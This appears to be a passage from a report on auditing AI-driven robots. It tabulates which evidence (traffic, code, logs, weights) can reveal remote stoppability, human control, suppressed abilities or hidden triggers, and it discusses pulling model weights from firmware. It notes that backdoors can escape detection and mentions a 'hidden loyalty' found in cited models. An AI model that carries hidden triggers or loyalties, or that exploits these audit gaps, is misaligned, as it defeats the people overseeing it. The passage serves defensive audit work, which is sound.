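| Can the maker stop it remotely? | Partly: shows a connection | Yes, if a test confirms the code works | Partly: shows past stops | No |
| Did it move as logged? | Partly, if commands cross the network | No | Partly: needs an outside measurement | No |
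| Was a person controlling it? | Partly: very low traffic makes this unlikely | No, only whether someone could | Partly, if it logs the mode | No |
| Which model was running? | Partly: a new pattern may indicate a change | Partly: shows the stored files | Partly: shows the recorded version | No |
| Why did it choose that movement? | No | Partly: explains hand-written rules | Partly: shows what came before | Partly: methods are still unreliable |
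| Does it have a suppressed ability? | No | Partly: can reveal unused functions | No | Yes, if retraining brings it out |
| Does it have a hidden trigger? | Partly, if the trigger occurs | Partly: can reveal triggers in code | Partly, if the trigger occurs | Partly: can reveal some learned triggers |

In the last two rows, the evidence can show that something is present but not that it's absent. Even with the complete weights, an auditor may miss some backdoors.

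### When the firmware contains the weights

An outside audit can sometimes obtain the weights, because a robot that runs its policy on board has to store them. If the model file is unencrypted, an auditor who copies the firmware gets the weights without the maker's help. The auditor also knows that the file came from a real robot on a particular date, which is harder to confirm when the maker supplies the weights.

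The auditor would also need the code that prepares the camera images and interprets the policy's output. This code is often in the same firmware. Makers may compress a model to fit the robot's processor, which can make it harder to calculate gradients or retrain it. The firmware is unlikely to contain the training data, which exposed the hidden loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models.

If the maker adapted a public model, the auditor could compare the two sets of weights and run both models on the same images. Differences in their actions would show where to look further, though most would probably come from ordinary training for the robot's tasks. If the planner runs in a data centre, the auditor could study how the robot picks up a knife but not how it decides to pick one up.
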